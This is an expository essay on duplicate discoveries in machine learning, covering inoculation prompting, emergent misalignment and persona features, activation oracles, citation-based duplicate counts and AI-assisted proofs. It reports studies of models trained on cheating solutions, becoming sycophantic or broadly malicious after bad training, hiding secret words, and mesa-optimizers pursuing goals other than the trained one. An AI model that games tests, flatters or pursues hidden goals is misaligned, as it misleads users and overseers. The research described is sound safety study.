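Wichers's team put more effort into checking that the model still learned useful skills. With two of the team's four instructions, a model trained only on cheating solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training. In four of the five cases the team checked, instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But wording also mattered a good deal, since changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective at reducing sycophancy.

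The two papers share a procedure, a finding and an explanation, which makes them a closer match than most pairs of experimental papers. However, their results conflict on mixed data. Tan's team found that a general request for malice had little effect when only half the examples were malicious, while Wichers's team found that a request to cheat worked well when half the solutions were honest. Members of both teams compared these results in the comments under their announcement, and one suggested follow-up experiments.

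### When the teams found out about each other

According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, each team learned of the other's work too late in the research for merging the projects to be worthwhile. They still agreed on a name, which Tan's team proposed, and released the papers together. Wichers and colleagues give a matching account in their acknowledgements. Because the teams coordinated the release, the lag between the papers is not evidence of how far apart in time the discoveries were.

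Each team also had earlier work that pointed towards the result. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke had co-written the February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment. It included a control experiment in which the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. This was effectively inoculation prompting, though the paper did not use that term. Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, who advised Wichers's team, had run almost the reverse experiment and reported on LessWrong that removing an explanatory instruction from the training data made a model cheat more.

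All of this and a closely related technique were public before October. In July 2025, Anthropic's paper on persona vectors described "preventative steering", which pushes a model towards a bad trait during training but not afterwards. Tan and colleagues say the same paper found that a version using prompts could work in principle. Henry Sleight is an author of both the persona vectors paper and Wichers's. Inoculation prompting therefore looks like a real duplicate, but the step both teams took was fairly small. They turned scattered observations into a general method and tested it on many behaviours.

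Both teams describe a third paper as concurrent, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues posted on 14 October 2025. In their method, the model writes answers under an instruction not to misbehave, and is then trained on those answers as if they were replies to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The paper extends the idea to reinforcement learning, which neither of the other papers had tried. But four of its nine authors (Azarbal, Gillioz, Wichers and Aram Ebtekar) also co-wrote Wichers's paper, so it can't count as a third independent discovery.

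### Does inoculation only hide the behaviour?

Any fixed phrase in the training prompts can make a method like this look better than it is. If every training example begins with the same sentence about the planet Venus, the model may learn to show the new behaviour mainly after that sentence, an effect called conditionalization. Its behaviour then changes little in tests without the sentence, even though the sentence has nothing to do with the behaviour.

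Researchers who repeated seven of the two teams' set-ups concluded that conditionalization explains part of the benefit in at least some of them, but could not determine how much. Irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed a trait too. When the researchers reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that no fixed phrase remained, the model sometimes recovered the skill it was meant to learn, but the unwanted behaviour often returned too.

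Conditionalization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both original teams had tried irrelevant prompts, such as "Do not write any code in C#", and found them much less effective. In the repeat of the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait.

The more important finding for safety is that the misaligned behaviour can return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against emergent misalignment still gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including a benign one. Tan's team had also found that some prompts brought the misalignment back. A developer who tested such a model only with its usual prompt could easily miss this. Wichers and colleagues report that longer training weakened inoculation's effect in some cases, and that some inoculated models became more willing to follow harmful requests.

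### Three accounts of emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. The model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. After OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it answered "Rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money.

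Three groups then looked for the cause in the model's activations. In mid-June 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activations for aligned answers from its average for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them better behaved.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) published OpenAI's account, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, less than two weeks later. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected 1,000 that had become more active after bad training. They steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest responded to speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made GPT-4o malicious, and decreasing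 it suppressed misalignment in the models given the bad training.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. Tan's team explains inoculation in a similar way. If the prompt already includes an instruction to be malicious, training puts less pressure on the model to change its usual character.

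Anthropic's persona vectors followed in late July. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a character trait. It then takes the difference between average activations, much as Soligo's team did, to produce a vector that researchers can use to monitor or suppress the trait.

Soligo's team and OpenAI both found that a single direction in a model's activations can be used to increase or reduce broad misalignment, but they used different methods and models. The persona vectors paper uses the same subtraction as Soligo's team but applies it to character traits in general. The first two results were probably independent, because they appeared less than two weeks apart. That left OpenAI very little time to run its experiments after seeing the earlier paper, and those experiments also covered reinforcement learning and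 data from eight areas of advice. The case that Anthropic's result was independent is weaker, because Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey, who both worked on the persona vectors paper, had commented on OpenAI's paper.

All three papers followed within about five months of Betley's. OpenAI took its 44 test questions from that paper, which Evans had co-written. The groups duplicated parts of an explanation for an effect that Betley's paper had already reported.

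Later work mostly supports the persona account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering aligned models with single features raised their rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and the web documents most closely linked to the features included stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant directions before training any misaligned model, which suggests that the training that causes misalignment uses directions already in the model.

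*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments produced misalignment, but the results depended heavily on small details of the training data, and it found limited evidence for a stable internal signature. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an effect of answer length. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's report that about 120 examples of secure code had nearly eliminated misalignment. The steering results look more secure, since different teams have obtained them in different models.

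### Describing activations in words

In December 2025, two groups published models that answer questions about another model's activations. The two papers are 37 apart in arXiv's numbering. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations into a language model's input by rescaling each one to the length of the model's own activations and adding it to them. They then ask the model questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first compress each token's activations into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A second model answers the question from those concepts alone, so a person can check which concepts its answer depended on.

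Both groups built openly on LatentQA, a 2024 method for training a model to answer questions about activations. Because labelled questions are scarce, both added the same new training task, predicting nearby text from activations, which can use any text as training data. Karvonen's team predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, and Huang's team, at the research organisation Transluce, predicted the next 16.

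The tests hardly overlap. Karvonen's team tested its oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Transluce tested whether its decoder could recognise a dangerous request disguised as part of a dream. The decoder succeeded half the time, and every other method succeeded less than 30% of the time.

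These projects are parallel follow-ups that duplicated one step. Their preprints appeared too close together for either team to have used the other's, although Karvonen's team cites earlier work by Transluce. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are not a third independent case because two of their lead authors had worked on Activation Oracles.

The duplicated step may also need more work. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the text-prediction task, though its authors expect the largest future gains to come from improving that kind of training. They also warn that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text without revealing anything about what the model was doing. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by another team, reports that the oracles were of little use on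 safety tasks and very difficult to evaluate.

### Shared mentors and early readers

The same few people appear again and again in these papers:

| Person | Author of | Thanked for comments or discussion in |
|---|---|---|
| Owain Evans | Emergent misalignment, persona vectors, Activation Oracles | OpenAI's persona features, Tan's inoculation paper |
| Samuel Marks | Wichers's inoculation paper, Activation Oracles | OpenAI's persona features, Tan's inoculation paper |
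| Jack Lindsey | Persona vectors | OpenAI's persona features, Activation Oracles |
| Henry Sleight | Persona vectors, Wichers's inoculation paper | None of these |
| Dan Mossing | OpenAI's persona features | Activation Oracles |

Marks's role is the hardest to interpret, because he was the senior author of one inoculation paper and commented on the other. He could have passed the idea to his own team if he saw Tan's work early, but his comments are no evidence against independence if he saw it only after the teams had discovered the overlap. The acknowledgements don't give dates. People usually comment on a draft after the main experiments are finished, so a name in the acknowledgements is a much weaker link than a shared author.

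Ideas can spread through fellowships before drafts circulate. Several members of Wichers's team belonged to the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs new researchers with mentors. Azarbal and Gillioz wrote the recontextualization paper as MATS fellows, Adam Karvonen developed Activation Oracles there, and another group of fellows tested the oracles on safety tasks. A mentor who discusses one project with the fellows on another can pass on a half-formed idea without anyone thinking of it as copying. Neither project's paper would then cite a source for the idea, because nobody would have published one.

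Forums have a similar effect, but their posts are dated. Wichers's team adapted its sycophancy experiment from a LessWrong post that Azarbal co-wrote, and Tan's team cites the same post. Anyone who looked only at preprints would miss this connection.

If the inoculation teams had learned of each other a few months earlier, they might have merged, as the Matryoshka SAE teams did, and their result would have looked like a discovery made by only one team.

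## How common are duplicates, and does shared use of AI add to them?

No one has reliably measured how often machine learning researchers duplicate each other's results. Lists of known cases can't be used to calculate a rate, and a 2026 attempt to count duplicates automatically at one large conference used a test that rejects some of the best-documented cases. Shared use of AI probably adds to the number of duplicates. In July 2026, two teams that had learned of a problem from the same talk gave it to the same AI model and posted the same cryptography result about three hours apart.

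### Finding duplicates through citations

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citations to look for pairs of papers that report the same discovery, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of papers to find them. If two papers report the same discovery, later researchers should use them in the same way, so the papers that build on one should resemble those that build on the other.

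Their program gives each paper two vectors, a past vector **p** and a future vector **f**. It starts at a paper, jumps to one of its references at random, then to one of that paper's references, and so on. After many such walks, it adjusts the vectors so that they predict which papers turn up together. The probability of meeting paper *j* soon after paper *i* is

Pr(*j* | *i*) = exp(**f**ⱼ · **p**ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(**f**ₖ · **p**ᵢ)

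This is the softmax used in attention, with **p**ᵢ as the query and the future vectors as keys. Training raises the probability by turning **f**ⱼ towards the past vectors of the papers that lead to *j*. If the same later papers lead to both *j* and *k*, **f**ⱼ and **f**ₖ turn in the same direction.

The researchers compare the directions of vectors using the cosine, which ignores length. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1, the highest possible, although the second is twice as long. The vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Ignoring length makes sense because length mostly reflects how often a paper turns up in the walks.

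Kim and colleagues applied this to 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. They kept the 18,417 pairs that had the closest future vectors and came out in the same year. They then checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and judged that 64 (80%) belonged to simultaneous discoveries.

However, their definition of a simultaneous discovery is broad. It includes cases where the same authors spread one discovery over several publications, which account for 30 of the 64 papers. Only the other 34, or 43% of the papers checked, had an independent counterpart. The evidence of independence was usually the authors' acknowledgement of the other work, which is weaker evidence than a dated draft.

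These percentages measure how often the method's suggestions are right, not how many physics papers have a duplicate. If the 43% rate held for all candidates, about 5% of the physics papers would have one. But the researchers checked only the most cited papers, where the vectors are most reliable, and the method must also miss some duplicates.

### The same method at ICLR

Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to machine learning, using 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. About 22,000 of them had enough citation data to get usable vectors. Instead of matching each paper with its closest neighbour, Huang took every pair from the same year with a cosine of at least 0.9 and then filtered the pairs:

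| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and cosine of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers in one of 113 topic groups | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic group | 4 |

The large drop at the third step shows that most of the similarity came from a lack of data. One pair of papers had a cosine similarity of 0.999 even though one was about networks with taxonomies and the other was about least-squares regression.

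Huang then checked the candidates' citations. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least 20% of the papers citing the less-cited one also cited the more-cited one. Of the 80 pairs with the highest cosines, 61 (76%) passed. Only 975 pairs (0.2%) in the original pool passed. Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics.

### Problems with the ICLR count

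The 0.2% figure is low partly because of how Huang built the pool. Each paper with a usable vector appears in about 43 candidate pairs on average, so even if each paper had exactly one twin, true pairs would make up only 2.3% of the pool. Kim and colleagues considered only the closest pairs, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

The citation data are also limited. Huang counted only citations between ICLR submissions, which excludes citations from NeurIPS or ICML papers. Two groups that send the same result to different conferences, as happened with the variational autoencoder, can't appear as a pair. The vectors may be unstable too. When Huang reran the method with fewer walks in a different order, the new ranking of papers by disruptiveness, which comes from the same vectors, bore almost no relation to the old one.

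The check also doesn't test whether two papers report the same result. If a paper has only three citations, a single later paper that cites both it and its partner produces an overlap of 33%, above the required 20%. That later paper could be a survey citing two unrelated papers. Of the top 80 pairs, 61 passed, and 60 of those paired papers from different topic groups.

The one remaining pair, two robotics papers from 2023, is the only same-topic duplicate that Huang names as confirmed. *Toward Learning Geometric Eigen-Lengths Crucial for Robotic Fitting Tasks* is about learning which measurements determine whether an object fits somewhere. *A Massively Parallel Benchmark for Safe Dexterous Manipulation* presents a set of tests for robot hands. The pair is almost certainly a false positive, because the papers are in the same field but have different results.

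The rule against direct citations causes the opposite error by excluding real duplicates. Researchers who discover that another group has the same result usually cite it, and conferences encourage them to. In physics, two teams announced the discovery of the particle now called the J/ψ meson on the same day in November 1974, and their papers cite each other. Kim and colleagues designed their vectors partly to handle such citations, which had badly distorted an older measure of disruptiveness. That measure ranks one of the J/ψ papers at the very bottom of physics papers, but in the top 1% if the mutual citations are removed. Huang adopted the new vectors but also used a check that rejects pairs in which one paper cites the other.

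The three flow-matching papers are a good test because they all appeared at ICLR 2023 and their main results are known to match. They have no authors in common, and one of Huang's topic groups is about flow matching. The three papers form three pairs, and Huang leaves three of the four same-topic pairs unnamed, so the flow-matching pairs could conceivably be among the candidates. But if the citation data are complete, they can't pass the check, because at least one paper in each of these pairs cites the other. The two Gumbel-softmax papers, from ICLR 2017, would fail for the same reason.

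Topic groups could also separate real duplicates. Liu and colleagues presented rectified flow as a way to transport one collection of examples to another, and Huang has a separate group for optimal transport. If an automatic sorter had put their paper in that group, the same-topic filter would have removed it because it used different language.

None of this shows that duplicates are common in machine learning. Huang suggests that preprints let researchers see each other's ideas early enough to build on them instead of repeating them. This is quite plausible and would be a form of pre-emption. Huang also points out that papers can look alike because they use the same benchmark. But a method that finds no convincing duplicate and excludes two known ones can't measure how rare duplicates are.

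### Why case lists can't give a rate

Lists of cases have a different bias, because a duplicate is listed only if somebody notices it, and people mostly notice duplicates of famous results. Several historians have written about backpropagation, and people have long argued over who deserves credit for it, but two papers with ten citations each get no such attention. Even Kim and colleagues found their first examples by examining landmark papers, including those that had won Nobel Prizes.

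A list of duplicates also leaves out the total number of results, so it can't show how common duplicates are. Twenty duplicates could come from 40 important results or from 4,000. Nor can a list show whether famous results have more duplicates because important problems attract more teams, or only seem to because people have searched harder for them.

Many duplicates are also never published, so no list or citation count includes them. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning has so many researchers that even specialists in narrow areas are bound to repeat each other's work. Their example is GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed independently at about the same time. Both teams found that much deeper networks worked better, though their designs differed. Karl and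 colleagues worry more about failures. If ten groups try the same idea and it doesn't work, they will probably publish nothing, and an eleventh group may try it again.

Rejected papers pose a similar problem. Huang could not find 71% of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions on arXiv or at any other venue. A team that finishes second is presumably more likely to have its paper rejected as unoriginal, so duplicates may be unusually common among these missing papers.

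A better estimate would start with a sample of results chosen without regard to whether they had twins, and then search thoroughly for a twin of each one. The 27 ICLR best-paper winners that Huang uses as case studies would be a reasonable start. Searching for their twins would give a rate, though only for prominent papers.

### One problem, one model and two proofs

The cryptography result of July 2026 concerns unclonable encryption, which aims to stop an attacker from turning one encrypted message into two readable copies. It relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In the standard test, the attacker gets the encrypted message without the key and splits it between two people, Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate. Both then learn the key, and each must say whether the message was 0 or 1. Under any scheme, they can both be right half the time, for example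 if Bob gets the whole encrypted message and Charlie guesses. A secure scheme keeps the chance that both are right very close to one half. Earlier schemes were too slow, fell short of this level of security or needed extra assumptions.

The new scheme encodes one bit in *n* qubits, the quantum version of bits. The key is a random choice from 4ⁿ − 1 possible measurements, each with two outcomes, one for 0 and one for 1. The sender prepares a random state that is certain to give the right outcome, and the recipient makes the measurement. The probability that Bob and Charlie both succeed is at most

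½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

This is about 51.6% for 10 qubits and 50.05% for 20.

The proof can't simply limit how well each person does. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide who gets the message, and the other person guesses. Each is right 75% of the time, but they disagree 50% of the time. The chance that both are right is half of what remains after subtracting the rate of disagreement from the sum of their success rates:

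(0.75 + 0.75 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.50

A proof therefore has to show that if both people do well separately, they must often disagree.

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted one version of this proof, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, posted the other. In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls the other team's construction and proof "essentially identical to ours". The only substantive difference is in the proof of one intermediate step. Ragavan used the pattern of signs that appears when two measurements swap places, while Ananth and Sahai used the fact that different measurements are mathematically at right angles to each other.

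According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the problem in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before and failed. This time he gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system that runs four AI agents in parallel by default. He let it work for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds. In the first rounds, the agents proved only weaker bounds. He pushed them towards simpler methods, and they found a complete proof in the sixth round.

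Ananth and Sahai used the same model inside a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles, that helps AI models propose and criticise solutions. They submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July, three hours and 18 minutes before Ragavan submitted his.

The evidence that the teams worked separately is unusually good. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew of the other. Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students, discovered the overlap before either preprint was public. Ragavan sent him a draft, and he heard about the other proof the same day in a meeting with Ananth.

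This is a duplicate because the teams did not copy each other, but both got the problem from the talk and the main ideas of their proofs from the model. Similarly, Koller and Königstein had both been talking to Freud about cocaine. Two different workflows led to the same proof, which is good evidence that this model could find it fairly reliably, but much weaker evidence that two groups of people would have found it without the model.

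The scheme was not entirely new either. Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing something like it. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several colleagues had published a closely related scheme earlier that year. Their version used a much smaller set of measurements, too small to bring the attackers' chance of success as close to one half as researchers wanted. The July papers used the full set and proved that the scheme was secure. Broadbent told *Scientific American* that, in hindsight, this had been an obvious thing to look into.

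Other researchers were close. Later in July, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) studied a broad family of schemes that includes this one. Pierre Botteron had co-written the earlier paper with Broadbent, so this group had its own route to the problem. The July paper did not duplicate the whole result, but it suggests that a proof might have come soon anyway.

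The two teams have since merged their papers. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, state that the model found the construction and proof in "concurrent and independent" conversations, and they include both proofs of the step that differed. The merged paper has the same title as Ananth and Sahai's original, so readers could easily mistake the two discoveries for one, as with the Matryoshka SAEs.

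### Two different models

Cases with different models avoid part of this problem. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, an October article in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, Samoilova (2026) reported that the two companies' models had reached that result independently. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no algorithm can solve every case of a standard kind of logic puzzle in much less than exponential time. Computer scientists had used it for years to argue that other problems are hard.

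AI companies train their models on much of the same published mathematics, and both companies here have good reason to try famous open problems. A coincidence between two such competitors is therefore less surprising than one between unconnected groups, though the tendencies of a single model can't explain it.

*AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 5 December 2026) reports that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind encryption. These findings count as duplicates only if both models found the same weakness.

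### How often language models repeat research ideas

An experiment gives another reason to expect more duplicates. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. After they removed any idea too similar to an earlier one, only about 200 per topic (5%) were left. Expert reviewers nevertheless rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. An idea can seem original to a reviewer who sees it once, even if the model generates the same idea for many other users.

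As a rough illustration, suppose two laboratories each pick ten ideas at random from the same pool of 200 different ideas. The chance that they share at least one is about 41%, compared with about 2.5% if the pool held 4,000. In practice, laboratories would probably overlap less, because they write different prompts and give the model different papers to read. But they could overlap more if they also ask the same model to rank the ideas.

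Models repeat published work as well as their own output. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. If a researcher carried out one of these without recognising the source, the result would look like a rediscovery, although the model may have learned the idea from the original paper.

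Switching to another company's model may not do much to reduce duplication. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and found that different models often produced very similar answers. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Most of the requests were not research questions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about science.

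None of these experiments followed ideas through to finished papers. Researchers discard most ideas, and two groups can start from the same suggestion and end up with different results. Groups working on the same mathematical problem are less likely to diverge, because they are trying to prove the same statement. Shared use of AI has therefore probably raised the duplication rate most for well-defined open problems, where a model can do most of the work and researchers can check its answer.

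### More papers, more coincidences

Growth in the number of papers would produce more duplicates even if nobody used AI. If each paper reported one result drawn at random from 10,000 possibilities, the expected number of matching pairs would be about 0.5 among 100 papers and about 2 among 200. Doubling the number of papers would roughly quadruple the number of matching pairs and double the share of papers that have a duplicate. ICLR submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, though the number of possible results must also have grown as the field expanded.

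AI has contributed to the recent growth in papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. The submission figures don't show how many of the extra papers repeat one another. To show that shared models make researchers converge, someone would have to find more duplicates than the growth in papers alone would produce.

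## Which contributions have no known duplicate?

Discoveries made only once are even harder to count than duplicated ones, because the absence of a duplicate leaves no record. Five contributions are plausible candidates: a theory of mathematical uncertainty, a statistical theory that covers neural networks, a way of thinking about misaligned AI, a dataset of labelled photographs, and a strange effect in language models. None has a known duplicate when described narrowly, but the likely reasons differ.

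### Why a missing twin proves little

Pre-emption makes Merton's claim that singletons are really multiples very hard to refute, at least for results that everyone in a field has read. Patents give a rough idea of the effect's strength. In 2000 the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted them. According to research that the economist Matt Clancy reviews in *How common is independent discovery?*, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones then fell by 5 to 15%.

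A duplicate may also exist but be unpublished. Structural biologists usually deposit a finished protein model in a confidential database before they publish, and researchers used these deposits to find that two teams had completed closely related work on 2.9% of proteins. Machine learning has no such archive, so if another team publishes first, the slower team's draft may never become public. Other duplicates may be public but hard to recognize because they are described in another field's terms, as Linnainmaa's work on rounding errors was.

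The strongest test of whether a result is hard to duplicate is whether anyone else finds it during a long period when it is available but ignored. Publication then stops hardly anyone from discovering it independently, so the absence of a second discoverer suggests that it was hard to find. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and more than thirty years passed before other biologists found them again. Backpropagation fails this test because, although few people read Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, Werbos had the method by 1974 and several others reached it in the next decade or so. The test is weaker if people ignored a result because they had no use for it, since they wouldn't have been looking for it either.

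Political separation, like neglect, can keep researchers from learning about existing work. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, a sharper split than machine learning has ever had. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

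The forum thread *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* suggests some weaker tests, such as whether everybody in a small field agrees that nobody else was close to the same discovery. The commenter who proposed this test also doubted it, since experts may just be gracious and can't know what their students would have found a year later.

### Logical induction

People can be uncertain about how a hidden coin landed, but also about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Calculation alone can settle the second question. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of doubt. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

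In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Suppose a slow program can print only one digit, and the market prices "it prints 0" at 70 cents and "it prints 1" at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and will owe at most $1. If the market keeps mispricing other programs this way, the trader's profits grow without limit.

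The narrow result is a criterion and an algorithm that meets it. Roughly, the criterion requires that no trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits using a strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. Each day, the algorithm merges more traders into one and finds prices at which this combined trader would not buy or sell. Because many statements are never proved or disproved, the algorithm values shares in every world that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that paying out only on proofs would have produced a market in what is provable.

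Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, it can't choose which questions to spend time on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Much of the groundwork was old. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Ian Hacking proposed weakening the classical betting arguments for probability in 1967, and Ellery Eells called for something similar in 1990. In 2012 Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used a betting market as a learning algorithm, and in 2013 Scott Aaronson argued that any solution would need ideas from computational complexity. The last step had been possible for about three years if it depended on Aaronson's argument, or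 for several decades if it required only Hacking's proposal and the idea of polynomial time.

No independent version has become known in the ten years since. The shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is by the same five people. A participant in the forum thread who knew the earlier literature judged that nobody else had been close. Another described an unpublished, slightly weaker criterion that is equivalent for any computable market. A second team could therefore have reached the same result in practice from a different definition.

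Very few people were working on the question, because most statisticians and engineers can do their work well enough without a theory of uncertainty about arithmetic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all five authors worked, was one of the few places that paid people to study it.

### Singular learning theory

Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, which have one best parameter setting and get clearly worse in every direction away from it. Neural networks are usually not regular. The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate backpropagation computes *w*₁*w*₂*x*. If the right output is always zero, the network is perfect whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form two crossing lines instead of a point. Models like this are called *singular*. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*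 (2024) notes that any model with hidden variables or layers of structure needs the theory of singular models.

The crossing lines make good settings much easier to find. Suppose both weights range from −1 to 1, and a setting is good if its error is below 0.0001. About 5.6% of settings are good if the error is (*w*₁*w*₂)², but only about 0.008% are if it is *w*₁² + *w*₂², as in a regular model. Making the threshold 100 times stricter divides the first share by about 7 and the second by 100.

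The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe described this rate of shrinkage with a number λ, which is ½ for the singular example and 1 for the regular one. His main result concerns the free energy *F*, a score that is lower when the data support a model better. For *n* examples it is

*F* = *nS* + λ log *n* + smaller terms

where *S* is the average loss of the true rule. In a regular model λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the standard penalty for complexity. A singular model can have a much smaller λ, so counting a network's weights can greatly overstate its complexity.

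The dates support calling Watanabe's theory ahead of its time. It relies on a theorem about simplifying singular shapes that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) dates Watanabe's use of the theorem to 2001, so the central tool had been available for 37 years. Few deep learning researchers used his theory in the next two decades, and an advocate in the forum thread complains that papers still often assume networks are regular. No one is known to have derived the formula again in that time, so the theory comes closer than the other candidates to passing the test of neglect. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) lists Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer's criterion for singular models alongside Watanabe's, but theirs appeared in 2016 and built on his results.

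On the other hand, few people were interested in singular models and also knew modern algebraic geometry well, so the 37 years may show only that the two fields had little contact. Watanabe also didn't invent λ. His *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) calls it well known in algebraic geometry. He connected it to learning, which is a narrower achievement than creating a new kind of mathematics, though not a small one.

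Critics also question how much the theory explains. One participant in the thread argued that it mostly extends an older derivation to models in which many parameter settings express the same hypothesis, without explaining why networks generalise well. An advocate who had compared the theory to Newton's law of gravitation later conceded part of this. The theory also has practical limits. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, notes that exact values of λ exist only for particular singular models and that no broadly applicable method has been found. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) adds that the theory describes the limit of unlimited data and often requires checking technical conditions. These objections don't affect who found the theory first, but they may help explain why so few people went looking for it.

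### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) contributed a set of concepts in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it finds also searches for good plans, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

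In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It would score the same in training whether it learned to seek doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully navigate to the furniture. They call the gap between the training objective and the learned goal the *inner alignment* problem. The *outer alignment* problem is the gap between the training objective and what the programmers wanted.

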